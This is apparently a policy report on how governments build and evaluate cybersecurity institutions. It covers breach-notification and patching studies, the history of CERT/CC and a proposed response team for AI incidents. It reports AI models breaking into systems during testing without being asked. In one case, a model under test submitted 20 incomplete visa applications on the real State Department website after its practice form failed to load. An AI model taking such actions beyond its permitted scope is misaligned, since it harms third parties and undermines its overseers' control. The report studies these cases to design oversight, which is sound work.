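The wave of attacks that began in October fits Birkland's conditions poorly and the conditions for slow crises better. It has no single date or place. Agencies disclosed their breaches one after another through November, so officials generally knew before the public. Doubts about AI's share of the damage and about the November outages make it even less clear what happened. But the incidents accumulated fast and were still coming in early December. If they continue for several more months, they will match the COVID-19 pattern, with more than one window for policy change and much emergency relief in the first.

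On 17 November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the White House task force on AI. They asked the task force to convene AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and agencies, and to speed up work on defensive tools that find and fix flaws automatically. They also wanted CISA to get those tools into banks, hospitals and utilities (Greig and Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). None of these proposals requires a new agency and most need no new law, which is consistent with first responses since 1988.

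Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November and take control in January 2027. Geller (2026), in *What to expect from Democrats' cybersecurity agenda in Congress*, expects closer scrutiny of CISA, faster work on AI security and a revival of cybersecurity grants for struggling local utilities. Lieu, now in the House Democratic leadership, wants the shutdown bill passed in the session between the election and the new year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Elections also created an opportunity for new institutions in Lithuania, but the winners there could govern. The new majority in Congress can hold hearings and demand documents on its own, but a law needs President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Such a law would most likely pass as part of a must-pass measure such as the annual defence bill, as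 happened in 2020.

*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a House committee heard on 2 December about a series of break-ins over the past six months by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Explanations for the incidents still differ widely. Democrats want the companies to secure the systems they test, and legislators from both parties have outlined a bill called the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and set civil penalties. Eric Burlison, a Republican, first wanted to know where existing law falls short. The main US anti-hacking statute requires intent, and in many of the cases no person had asked the model to break in. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, attributed the incidents to human decisions, since people built the test environments, issued the credentials and started the runs.

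These explanations lead to different institutions. If the problem is models that slip out of control, the remedy is someone with the power to shut them down. If it is careless testing, a duty of reasonable care, enforced by courts or an existing regulator, might be enough. Neither remedy would address Vapor Panda, which attacked with Chinese models that no American order can recall. There is a real chance that the public will conflate the July disclosure with the autumn wave, and that harm from AI-enabled attacks will lead to a law aimed at unauthorised agent actions, much as the September 11 hijackings led to the Patriot Act.

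The July disclosure and the autumn wave are both only potential focusing events until Birkland's two-year test can be applied, in July 2028 for the disclosure and a few months later for the wave. The July disclosure fits the definition, led to a bill in two days and was still the leading example at a hearing more than four months later. However, no federal law had followed by early December, and a resignation seems to have influenced the Senate more. The autumn wave did far more harm but lacks a single story that people remember. The election isn't a focusing event under either definition because it belongs to the politics stream, though it may matter more than both incidents. A law is more likely to be named after the July disclosure, although the autumn wave is more likely to persuade legislators to vote for it.

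## Measuring whether an institution improved security

The response team founded after the Morris worm has lasted 38 years, which shows that it kept its funding but not that it made American computers harder to break into. To measure that effect, an evaluator has to estimate how many attacks would have succeeded if the institution had never existed, which nobody can observe. Researchers have tried this for only a few cyber policies. Two of the best studied are the American laws that require companies to tell people when their data is stolen, and a federal list of software flaws that attackers are using.

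### Why incident counts mislead

The number of reported attacks is a poor measure of whether an institution improved security. Many victims don't report attacks, and others never notice them. Ransomware gangs also inflate the count. Verizon warned in the 2026 edition of its annual data breach study that gangs repost old breaches and invent new ones to look more fearsome, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

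A new reporting duty raises the number of recorded breaches even if no more occur. Before a state passed a breach-notification law, a company that lost customer records could stay silent, and afterwards the same loss entered the statistics. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) declined to use breach counts in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* because breaches seem to increase once such a law takes effect. Incident-reporting laws for critical infrastructure will have the same effect.

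The threat also changes while the institution is at work. CISA added 324 flaws to its list of those under attack between January and 27 November 2026, up from 224 by the same point in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). An agency that worked as well as it had the year before would still have had worse results. Evaluators can just as easily give an institution too much credit. Governments create institutions after unusually bad incidents, and a calmer period tends to follow whatever anyone does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A board set up the month after a catastrophe can therefore nearly always point to an improvement, whether or not it caused it.

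### Activity and results

Activity, such as sending alerts, publishing reports and holding meetings, is easier to count than results, such as faster patching, fewer victims and shorter outages. The institution also controls its own activity.

CISA's *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* reports both activity and results. Federal agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of flaws in the catalog since November 2021. This figure measures activity, and it rises whenever there are more flaws to fix. The share of the catalog's flaws that agencies left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent. That is a result, but only an intermediate one, because fixing a flaw helps only if somebody would have attacked it.

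The number of flaws fixed and the number left open can both rise. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which draws on more than a billion records from the security company Qualys, reports that organisations closed more listed flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year. Yet the number still open four weeks after listing grew from 31 million to 184 million in four years, because the total grew nearly eightfold. Qualys sells automated patching tools, which is a reason to be sceptical of its conclusion that only automation can close the gap, but not of its counts.

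An agency can meet its patching deadlines without improving its security. Federal agencies used to have three weeks to fix most newly listed flaws, but the security company Rapid7 has found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (reported in Pogorelec, 2026). An agency could therefore have met every three-week deadline and still patched flaws after attackers had begun exploiting them.

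### Adding a comparison group

The simplest way to evaluate a rule is to measure an outcome before and after the rule takes effect and subtract. This works only if nothing else affected the outcome. To allow for other changes, the evaluator measures the same outcome over the same period in a group the rule did not cover. The change in that group is an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, and subtracting it from the change in the covered group gives an estimate of the rule's effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

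Suppose a country orders its large water utilities to fix known security flaws within two weeks and exempts small ones. These invented figures are break-ins per 100 utilities per year.

| Invented example | Year before the rule | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large utilities (covered) | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Small utilities (exempt) | 15 | 24 | +9 |

Attackers were busier everywhere, so the 30 percent rise in break-ins at the large utilities does not show that the rule failed or did harm. Break-ins at the small utilities rose by 9, or 60 percent. If the large utilities had also suffered 9 more, they would have reached 29 instead of 26, which would mean the rule prevented about 3, or 10 percent. If their break-ins had instead grown by 60 percent, they would have reached 32, which would mean the rule prevented 6, or 19 percent. The rule helped under either assumption, but the data in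 the table cannot show which one is right.

Both calculations assume that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Nobody can prove this, but an evaluator can check whether their trends were parallel in earlier years. The comparison is also biased if the rule indirectly affects the small utilities. It exaggerates the benefit if attackers give up on the large utilities and turn to the small ones, and understates the benefit if small utilities copy the rule voluntarily.

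If the order also made large utilities report break-ins that they used to conceal, recorded break-ins would rise in the covered group alone, and the extra reporting would look like harm in the comparison. Evaluators can avoid this by using an outcome that someone other than the utilities records, such as outside scans or insurance claims.

### Breach-notification laws and identity theft

California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009. Because states adopted the laws at different times, those without a law could serve as a comparison group for those with one. Romanosky and colleagues measured identity theft by victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, so the outcome did not depend on what companies chose to disclose. Their data covered 50 states over 16 half-year periods. They controlled for permanent differences between states,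 nationwide changes over time, income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud and related credit laws.

Complaints rose from 53.7 per 100,000 people in 2002 to 86.8 in 2009, just as the laws spread. Anyone comparing national figures before and after would have blamed the laws for a 62 percent increase. But states with a law had 5.7 percent fewer complaints than states that had no law at the time (margin of error 1.7 to 9.8 percent). Romanosky and colleagues put the reduction at 6.1 percent in the version published in a journal. An earlier version, with data only to 2007, found a reduction of about 2 percent, according to Schneier in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The estimate also depended on the choice of model, as it did for the invented utilities. When complaints were measured per 100,000 people instead of in proportional terms, the reduction was about 4 percent and only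 marginally significant.

The three researchers checked whether states with the worst identity theft had passed laws first, and found no link between a state's theft rate and how early or quickly it acted. They also counted mentions of identity theft in local newspapers, to allow for the possibility that the laws made people more likely to complain.

The estimated effect may be too large to believe. The study describes it as a fall in identity theft from data breaches, but the complaints do not separate causes, so the 5.7 percent applies to all identity theft. Breaches caused at most about 35 percent of the cases with a known cause. If the laws reduced only breach-related theft, they prevented roughly one in six of those cases. That is a large effect for notification letters, which 44 percent of victims ignored in a survey the study cites.

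The laws might also have improved security by making companies fear that customers would leave after they disclosed a breach. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether customers left Home Depot, an American home-improvement chain that lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. Telang had also worked on the 2011 study. The paper compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's, a rival chain, within three miles with 114 that did not, on the assumption that only customers of the first group had a nearby alternative. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effect of the breach with seasonal changes, and Lowe's could not serve as a comparison group because it would gain any customers Home Depot lost.

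The study found no loss of revenue in the ten or so weeks after the disclosure. However, the sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 16 percent. The estimate for customer visits is tighter and makes a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely. This is decent evidence that shoppers did not punish one retailer, but it provides little evidence about companies whose customers are businesses with their own security departments.

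The 2011 study was possible because states adopted their laws at different times, but this staggered adoption is now a known source of error. States that already have a law become part of the comparison group for later adopters, which distorts the result if the law's effect changes over time. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses a method designed for this problem, staggered synthetic control. For each state that adopts a law, the method builds a weighted average of other states whose combined theft rate closely tracked that state's before adoption, then compares the two afterwards.

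Kesari also estimated the effects of the laws' provisions separately. A basic duty to notify consumers reduced identity-theft reports by about 3 to 5 percent, and a duty to tell a state regulator reduced them by about 10 percent. But making companies disclose breaches they considered low-risk increased reports by about 5 percent. This may explain why the 2011 study found that strict laws worked no better than lenient ones. That study classed laws with a low threshold for disclosure as strict, so it may have combined provisions with opposite effects. The 5 percent increase may not mean that more theft occurred, since people who receive more warnings may be more likely to report it.

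Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler, however, concluded that breach notification laws had little or no effect on security, according to George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024). They relied on the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's breach records, and disclosure laws could increase the number of breaches recorded. But they also found no later fall in misuse of the stolen data, which increased reporting would not explain. The most defensible reading is that basic notification improved security slightly at best, and that notifying a regulator probably helped more.

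### How long flaws stay open

Patching is a useful outcome to measure because outsiders can often see it. Companies scan the internet for machines running vulnerable software and record when each one stops being vulnerable. The evaluator also has to account for flaws that nobody has fixed yet. If the average repair time includes only completed repairs, an organisation that fixes two flaws in a day and ignores fifty looks excellent.

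Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed to follow patients, includes unfinished cases for as long as they were observed. Suppose scanners find a flaw on 100 servers and the owners fix 20 in the first week, leaving 80 percent open. Ten other servers then drop out of view, so they count only in the first week. In the second week, the owners fix 14 of the remaining 70, or a fifth. The estimated share still open is four-fifths of 80 percent, or 64 percent.

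CISA started its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue in November 2021, when it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix every listed flaw by a set date. Attackers had used fewer than 4 percent of all known flaws, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, so agencies could use the list to decide which flaws to fix first. CISA adds a flaw only when it has evidence of attacks and a remedy exists.

Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, applied survival analysis to scans of more than a million organisations by the security-ratings company Bitsight. Organisations fixed half of the flaws in the catalog within 174 days and half of the others within 621 days. But nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws were critical, the highest severity grade, compared with 30 percent of the others. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted critical ones, but listing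 made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. Flaws under attack also get news coverage and urgent warnings from the software's maker, so even the comparison among critical flaws does not isolate the effect of CISA's list.

Because the deadlines bind only federal agencies, a better comparison is how quickly those agencies and other organisations fixed the same flaws. Edwards found that federal agencies fixed 63 percent more listed flaws on time than everyone else did. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies fixed 53.6 percent on time and others fixed 34.2 percent. The scans cannot rule out that federal agencies were already quicker before 2021. CISA's own figures help a little because they measure change. Federal agencies cut their share of long-exposed flaws by 72 percent, while state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had volunteered for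 CISA's scans, but were not bound by the order, cut theirs by 31 percent. Volunteers are not a random sample, and CISA was evaluating its own work. Still, the two comparisons have different weaknesses and both favour federal agencies, so the order probably made agencies faster.

The latest data look worse. In Verizon's 2026 study, organisations fully fixed 26 percent of listed flaws, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median time to fix them rose from 32 days to 43, as CyberScoop reports. The typical organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix, up from 11. Verizon's Alex Pinto, the study's lead author, attributed the delay to this volume, not to lack of effort, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. These figures can't show that the list stopped working without a measure of how much repairs to *unlisted* flaws slowed in the same year. The data also predate the surge in AI-assisted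 hunting for flaws, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes.

Trends over several years can mislead in either direction. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of the most severe flaws, notes that those published since 2022 have had less time to show long delays, so recent repairs look quicker than they are. Attack dates are also unreliable. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), by members of Luxembourg's response team, found that most recorded exploitation dates are only the dates a catalogue listed the flaw. In its first measurement, 40 percent of the dates were wrong because one data collector had recorded the publication of attack code as an attack. Removing unusable records left only 59 flaws with evidence of exploitation before evidence of a patch. The European Union's list provides little independent confirmation, because all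 but 4 of the 1,632 entries examined in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) came from CISA's list.

### A new order to evaluate

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the 2021 order with one that sets deadlines by risk, partly because AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and the first attack (CISA, 2026). Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must check whether intruders got in before the fix. They have until about 7 December to meet the new deadlines in every case, according to *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026).

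An evaluator could track the same flaws at federal agencies and at similar organisations not covered by the order. The baseline should come from before June, because agencies could begin adjusting as soon as they saw the order's text. The number of intrusions found would be a poor outcome measure. It may rise even if the order works, because the compulsory checks will uncover break-ins that agencies used to miss.

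### Seven tests for an institution

Few of the bodies created since 1988 have had evaluations even as good as these. When nobody has measured an institution's effect, a designer can still ask whether it has what it would need to produce one. The tests below use CISA's list as the example.

| Test | What to ask | CISA's list of exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | Did a result improve more than it did in a comparable group? | Probably, for federal agencies; unclear elsewhere |
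| Legal powers | What can it order, and what happens to those who refuse? | Binds civilian federal agencies; the 2021 order had no penalty for missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* |
| Access to evidence | Can it see the facts without the consent of those it judges? | Federal agencies must allow scans; others volunteer |
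| Independence | Can it publish findings that embarrass its parent or its funders? | Weak, since CISA writes the rule and reports on its success |
| Money and staff | Are there enough for a bad year as well as an ordinary one? | Doubtful after cuts to CISA's budget and workforce |
| Speed | Does it act before most of the harm occurs? | Three weeks for most flaws under the old order, three days for the worst under the new one |
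| Survival | Does it still have users and funding once attention has faded? | Yes, after five years and a replacement order |

Some tests matter more for one institution than for another. A response team can manage without legal powers if victims call it willingly, but it does little good if it arrives a week late. A review board can take months, but it needs legal powers to get evidence that the people under investigation would prefer to withhold. Some tests also conflict. For instance, an official who creates a body by order can set it up quickly, but the body is less likely to last.

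## Setting up an emergency response team

Other countries copied the response team created after the Morris worm, and anyone designing a team for AI incidents will probably start from it. Its founders set it up because the people who knew how to stop the worm had trouble reaching the people whose computers it had disabled.

### Two days in November 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris released a worm that attacked computers running the Unix operating system. It got in by exploiting flaws in two common utility programs, guessing weak passwords, and using links between machines that accepted each other's users without a password. Copies piled up on each machine until it could do little but run them. The first reports came at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and by early morning the worm had reached thousands of computers at universities, NASA and the national laboratories. Experts said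 a slightly altered version could have erased files.

Accounts of the worm usually say it infected 6,000 computers. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report to Congress by the US government's audit office, traces the figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Somebody then applied that share to the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet. Other sites may have had fewer vulnerable machines than MIT. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections and losses of between $100,000 and $10 million. There was no official count because no organisation was responsible for making one.

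By late on 3 November, within a day of the worm's release, programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, whose version of Unix the worm exploited, had posted patches for both flaws. But they posted them on network bulletin boards, which many administrators could not reach because they had disconnected their sites to keep the worm out. People used telephones and fax machines instead, and some wondered whether the patch they had received was another virus, or whether the caller was really from MIT. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting fixes and had no Unix expert on site to choose between them. Most sites had removed the worm by the evening of 4 November, but almost a month later some had still not reconnected.

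The response succeeded mainly because the leading experts already knew one another. Two of them wrote that "the 'old boy' network worked." An administrator outside that circle did not know whom to call.

### A team without authority

On 8 November the National Security Agency (NSA) brought together more than 75 researchers and administrators, who asked for a central place to report problems and get fixes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had sponsored the internet's development, agreed to pay for one and chose the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, a research centre that the Defense Department already funded, to run it. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response, reports that DARPA and the institute had only "a handshake agreement." The Defense Department announced the CERT Coordination Center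 (CERT/CC) on 6 December, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week the manager, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time.

DARPA asked the centre to coordinate the response to emergencies, including rumours of attacks, to handle information about flaws and fixes, and to encourage better security among internet users. It could make recommendations but had no authority to enforce them. By the time of GAO's report it had a core of five people and more than 100 outside specialists who had agreed to take calls in their own fields. DARPA expected to fund the centre for three to five years, until users valued it enough to support it in some other way.

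GAO welcomed the centre but thought the internet needed more, because its more than 500 networks had no common management and agencies were starting separate response teams. It recommended that the President's science adviser form a group of the agencies that funded research networks. The group would set security policy for the whole internet, coordinate the response teams and involve users and software makers. It might also have settled how quickly makers should release fixes, which CERT/CC could not do. More than a month after the worm, several makers had reportedly still not supplied a patch. DARPA could set up CERT/CC quickly because it needed nobody else's money or consent, whereas GAO's proposal depended on several agencies sharing control. No single body ever gained that authority over the internet.

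### From one team to an international forum

In October 1989 a worm called Worms Against Nuclear Killers (WANK) spread through DECnet, a separate kind of network that NASA and other research organisations used. Analysts at different sites studied it independently and made small errors, so they didn't realise they were all looking at the same worm. Response teams existed by then, but they had no trusted way to share their findings.

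In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams set up a joint system. They renamed it the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992 because the old name had suggested that CERT/CC was in charge. Nine of the eleven founding members were US government agencies, and in March 1993 only five of the 21 members were foreign, all of them European. FIRST now has more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries.

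A team with no legal powers depends on victims being willing to tell it embarrassing information. Most of CERT/CC's first staff were not among the people who had stopped the Morris worm, and some had no background in security. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, joined because the team was short-staffed, and later became a leader in helping other teams start. Callers therefore had to trust the office itself, which answered at any hour and passed the problem to someone who understood it. CERT/CC's handbook for new teams ranked a willingness to follow procedures well above technical experience.

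Trust between teams was more personal. A team could join FIRST only if a member nominated it and two-thirds of the steering committee approved. Staff got to know each other at closed technical meetings, and usually at a restaurant afterwards. Building trust this way became harder as membership grew. By September 1996, 23 of the 59 members were commercial, and they might be competitors or bound by promises to customers. When the Melissa email virus spread around the world in March 1999, FIRST took almost four days to collect reports from its members and summarise the effects.

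European teams tried two remedies. EuroCERT, a central coordination service, ran as a pilot from 1997 and closed in 1999. Some teams found it too top-down or saw it as a competitor, and teams disagreed about whether it should only relay messages or also work on incidents. Trusted Introducer, a narrower service that started in 2000, lists genuine teams and, for a fee, checks whether a team follows published good practice. By 2006 it had listed 92 teams and accredited 48. Slayton and Clarke conclude that much of the system still depended on regional ties. One British team leader suggested that trust might not "scale" beyond a region.

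### How the model scores

CERT/CC was created very quickly and has survived. Its independence was also a strength. Because it sold no software and could not fine anyone, software makers and victims could both confide in it. DARPA's funding made it seem less neutral to foreigners, but other countries still copied it.

Countries often set up response teams after hackers within their borders had caused trouble for Americans. Denmark's academic network formed a team in 1991 after two Danish hackers tried to get into NASA's computers. Three Australian universities had a similar scare in 1992. NASA subsidised Australia's connection to the internet, so a failure to stop the hackers could have cost the country research funding. The Australian government rejected the universities' request for money, but they started a team in March 1993 after taking advice from existing teams. That team became AusCERT,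 which later published a paper on what new teams should settle early. Japan and Korea modelled their national teams on CERT/CC in 1996.

The copying of the model shows that people who ran networks found it useful, but whether it reduced the harm from attacks is unknown. Comparing countries that founded teams in different years would not answer this question, because many founded them when attacks were increasing.

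The model does worse on access to evidence. CERT/CC knew only what callers told it, and in the 1990s many callers complained that they sent in reports and heard little back. Another complaint was that the centre published warnings too slowly. It generally waited until a software maker had a fix, because attackers can also learn from a warning where to look. They can learn this from a published fix too. Berkeley released a patch for another Unix program in October 1988, and over the next two months intruders used the flaw it fixed to enter unpatched machines. One victim, the Mitre Corporation, had patched many of its computers but missed the one the intruders found. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, administrators were still waiting for the maker of some of their machines to supply a fix.

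Critics answered that secrecy left software makers with no reason to fix flaws quickly. In 1993 some of them started Bugtraq, a mailing list that published flaws in detail. CERT/CC responded in October 2000 by announcing that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. The deadline, adopted 12 years after the centre was founded, gave it some power over companies it could not command.

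National warnings were slow too. In May 2000, after the ILOVEYOU email virus, Jack Brock of GAO told a Senate subcommittee that alerts and coordination needed improvement (Brock (2000), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*). GAO had asked for a central security group eleven years earlier.

### AI teams and exchanges in December 2026

The Software Engineering Institute added an AI security incident response team in November 2023. In January 2025 CISA (2025) published a playbook for companies willing to share information about incidents involving AI systems. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Industries such as banking and electricity already have such centres, where members exchange warnings about attacks. The plan gave the job of setting up the AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's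 AI standards centre and the National Cyber Director, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Seven months later, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the AI-ISAC was still an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date, Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports. Officials have said little about it publicly since. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with CISA, the NSA and industry. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes participation voluntary. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in July and includes developers of open-source models, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse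 faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

In October the White House task force on AI asked Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. A day later three agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced models (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). CISA helped write those practices but has no visible place on the task force. Experts fear this will hamper its work with infrastructure operators (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

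| Body | Host | Job | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security incident response team | Software Engineering Institute | Analyse threats to AI systems | Dates from 2023 |
| AI-ISAC | Homeland Security and two other offices | Share warnings among companies | No opening date announced |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the NSA | Find flaws and coordinate patches | Open since July |
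| Process for AI companies to report incidents | White House task force | Tell federal officials about breaches | In design |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Nvidia | Exchange security findings | Plans announced in August |

*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the industry exchange. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) also argues for an AI threat fusion centre, where several agencies would pool their intelligence. Most of these bodies would collect information about threats and flaws, and none is obviously the one to call at night when somebody else's AI agent is inside a hospital's network. In 1988, DARPA first asked for a telephone line with someone always on duty.

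### The loss of money for states and cities

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is the closest thing American towns, counties and school districts have to a shared response team. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs it. For about two decades, federal money allowed it to offer most services free. CISA cut roughly $10 million of this support in March 2025 and let the funding agreement end that September. MS-ISAC began to charge for membership.

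The cut came about a year before the autumn wave, whose victims included state and local governments that CISA helped. Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The smallest need outside help most but have the least money for fees. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to restore the funding and wrote to every governor, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*.

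In September the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot in which state and local governments will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide what to fix first. That may help understaffed offices, but a body handling incidents would then be working with a company whose own models broke into Hugging Face in July. CERT/CC did not depend on the software makers whose flaws it published, so it never had quite this problem.

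### Choices for a team that handles AI incidents

A university or non-profit with a permanent channel to government looks like the best host for the team, and the Software Engineering Institute already has both CERT/CC and an AI team. CISA has the closest contact with infrastructure operators, but it is a weak candidate at present. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and has had no Senate-confirmed head since Trump returned to office. The NSA has the technical skill, but foreign teams and many companies would hesitate to confide in an intelligence agency. AI companies know their own models best, but they also have the most reason to conceal problems with them.

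The host matters more for AI incidents because outsiders have less of the evidence. In 1988 any competent laboratory could capture a copy of the worm and analyze it. When an AI agent breaks in, the company that runs the model usually holds the record of the agent's instructions and reasoning. In one case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. Only Anthropic could see why the department had received them. Before an emergency, a voluntary team would need to sign agreements with AI companies on which records the companies will keep and how quickly they will share them. These agreements would not help when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines.

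EuroCERT's failure suggests deciding what the team will do before it opens. National response teams should keep handling attacks that may have involved AI, because victims often cannot tell whether attackers used it. The clearest gap for a new team to fill is unauthorised actions by AI agents, where the urgent task is to find whoever runs the agent and get them to stop it. The team could also check rumours, as DARPA asked CERT/CC to do. During the November 2026 outages, the officials and companies who denied rumours had an interest in calming people, and a neutral team might have been easier to believe.

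Some of this work will cross borders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Such a channel is useful for the most serious incidents, but the Danish and Australian cases suggest that routine incidents are handled faster when technicians on both sides already know each other.

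Victims and AI companies will want to keep an attack secret, while everyone else will want a warning. A team can meet both needs by sending out the technical signs of the attack within hours, without naming the victim, and publishing a fuller account by a fixed deadline. The founding agreement should set that deadline, because companies will resist it more once they have something to conceal. Waiting 45 days was suitable in 2000, but it is far too long for a warning when intruders using AI can take over a network in hours. American companies also have a legal reason to hesitate, because the law that protects them when they share such information expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

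Every way of funding the team has a drawback. A government contract can last for decades, as CERT/CC's has, but an agency can also end one in months, as happened to MS-ISAC. Fees made Trusted Introducer self-supporting, but its members were organisations that could pay. For AI incidents, a compulsory charge on the largest developers would be fair, provided they had no say in how the team spent it. The charge would need a law, so a team that has to start within weeks will need an agency's money first. That money should cover a small permanent staff and a list of outside specialists like CERT/CC's. A larger emergency reserve of responders would need its own budget.

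## Getting software makers to prevent and fix flaws

A response team can warn people about a flaw, but the program's maker usually has to repair it. CERT/CC could only embarrass slow companies by publishing the flaws in their products, and for years no government did much more. Between 2001 and 2003, a series of worms spread through Microsoft's products and led the company to change its habits. The most durable institution the worms produced was a security programme inside Microsoft, which no law required.

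### Code Red and the owners who did not patch

In June 2001 the security company eEye announced a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software, that let an outsider take over the machine. Microsoft's bulletin about the patch is dated 18 June, while *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, dates the patch to 26 June. Either way, owners had at least two weeks to install it before a worm appeared on 12 July.

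The first version of Code Red spread slowly because its author had mistakenly made every copy try the same addresses in the same order. As a result, newly infected machines mostly probed addresses that other copies had already reached. On 19 July a version appeared that chose addresses at random. It infected 359,104 machines in under 14 hours, with a peak of more than 2,000 a minute, and stopped spreading at midnight only because its author had programmed it to stop. Between the 20th and the 28th of each month, the infected machines were supposed to flood a White House website with traffic.

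Moore and colleagues watched the outbreak from a block of nearly unused addresses, where almost any incoming traffic was suspicious. Most surprisingly, the number of infected machines rose at about eight in the morning and fell in the evening, which real web servers don't do. The researchers suspected that many were office computers whose users had no idea they were running a web server. They also found that Microsoft owned the networks with the most infected machines.

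From 24 July the researchers checked 10,000 of the original victims every day to see who had installed the patch. The news media had warned widely that the worm would start again on 1 August, but in the last week of July the patched share grew by only about 1.5 percent a day. It stood at 32 percent when the worm returned and infected about 275,000 addresses in a day, and it climbed to 64 percent only afterward. The researchers concluded that it seemed to take "a global, catastrophic incident to motivate us to respond" to a known threat. But the worm had already infected all of these machines in July, and even that had not led most of their owners to install the patch before it returned.

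By mid-August, owners had patched 66 percent of the infected machines in Britain and 60 percent in the United States, but only 20 percent in South Korea and 13 percent in China. Moore and colleagues blamed poor communication with countries that don't speak English. But Germany reached 56 percent, while English-speaking Australia reached only 37 percent. American universities reached 81 percent and commercial addresses only 56 percent, so having someone employed to maintain the machine may have mattered more than language.

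Three more worms followed. Nimda, in September 2001, spread through email, shared folders and infected web pages, and used back doors that a second Code Red worm had left behind. Slammer, in January 2003, reached most of its roughly 75,000 victims within ten minutes, through a flaw in database software that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Blaster appeared in August 2003, less than four weeks after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and infected hundreds of thousands of Windows PCs. It carried a message telling Bill Gates to stop making money and fix the software.

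### Microsoft stops work on Windows

By late 2001, Microsoft's customers were losing patience. After the Nimda worm, the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both Code Red and Nimda to start looking for alternatives to IIS, Microsoft's web server. In October Microsoft launched Windows XP as its most secure version yet, and in December the security firm eEye disclosed a flaw that let an outsider take over a computer running it.

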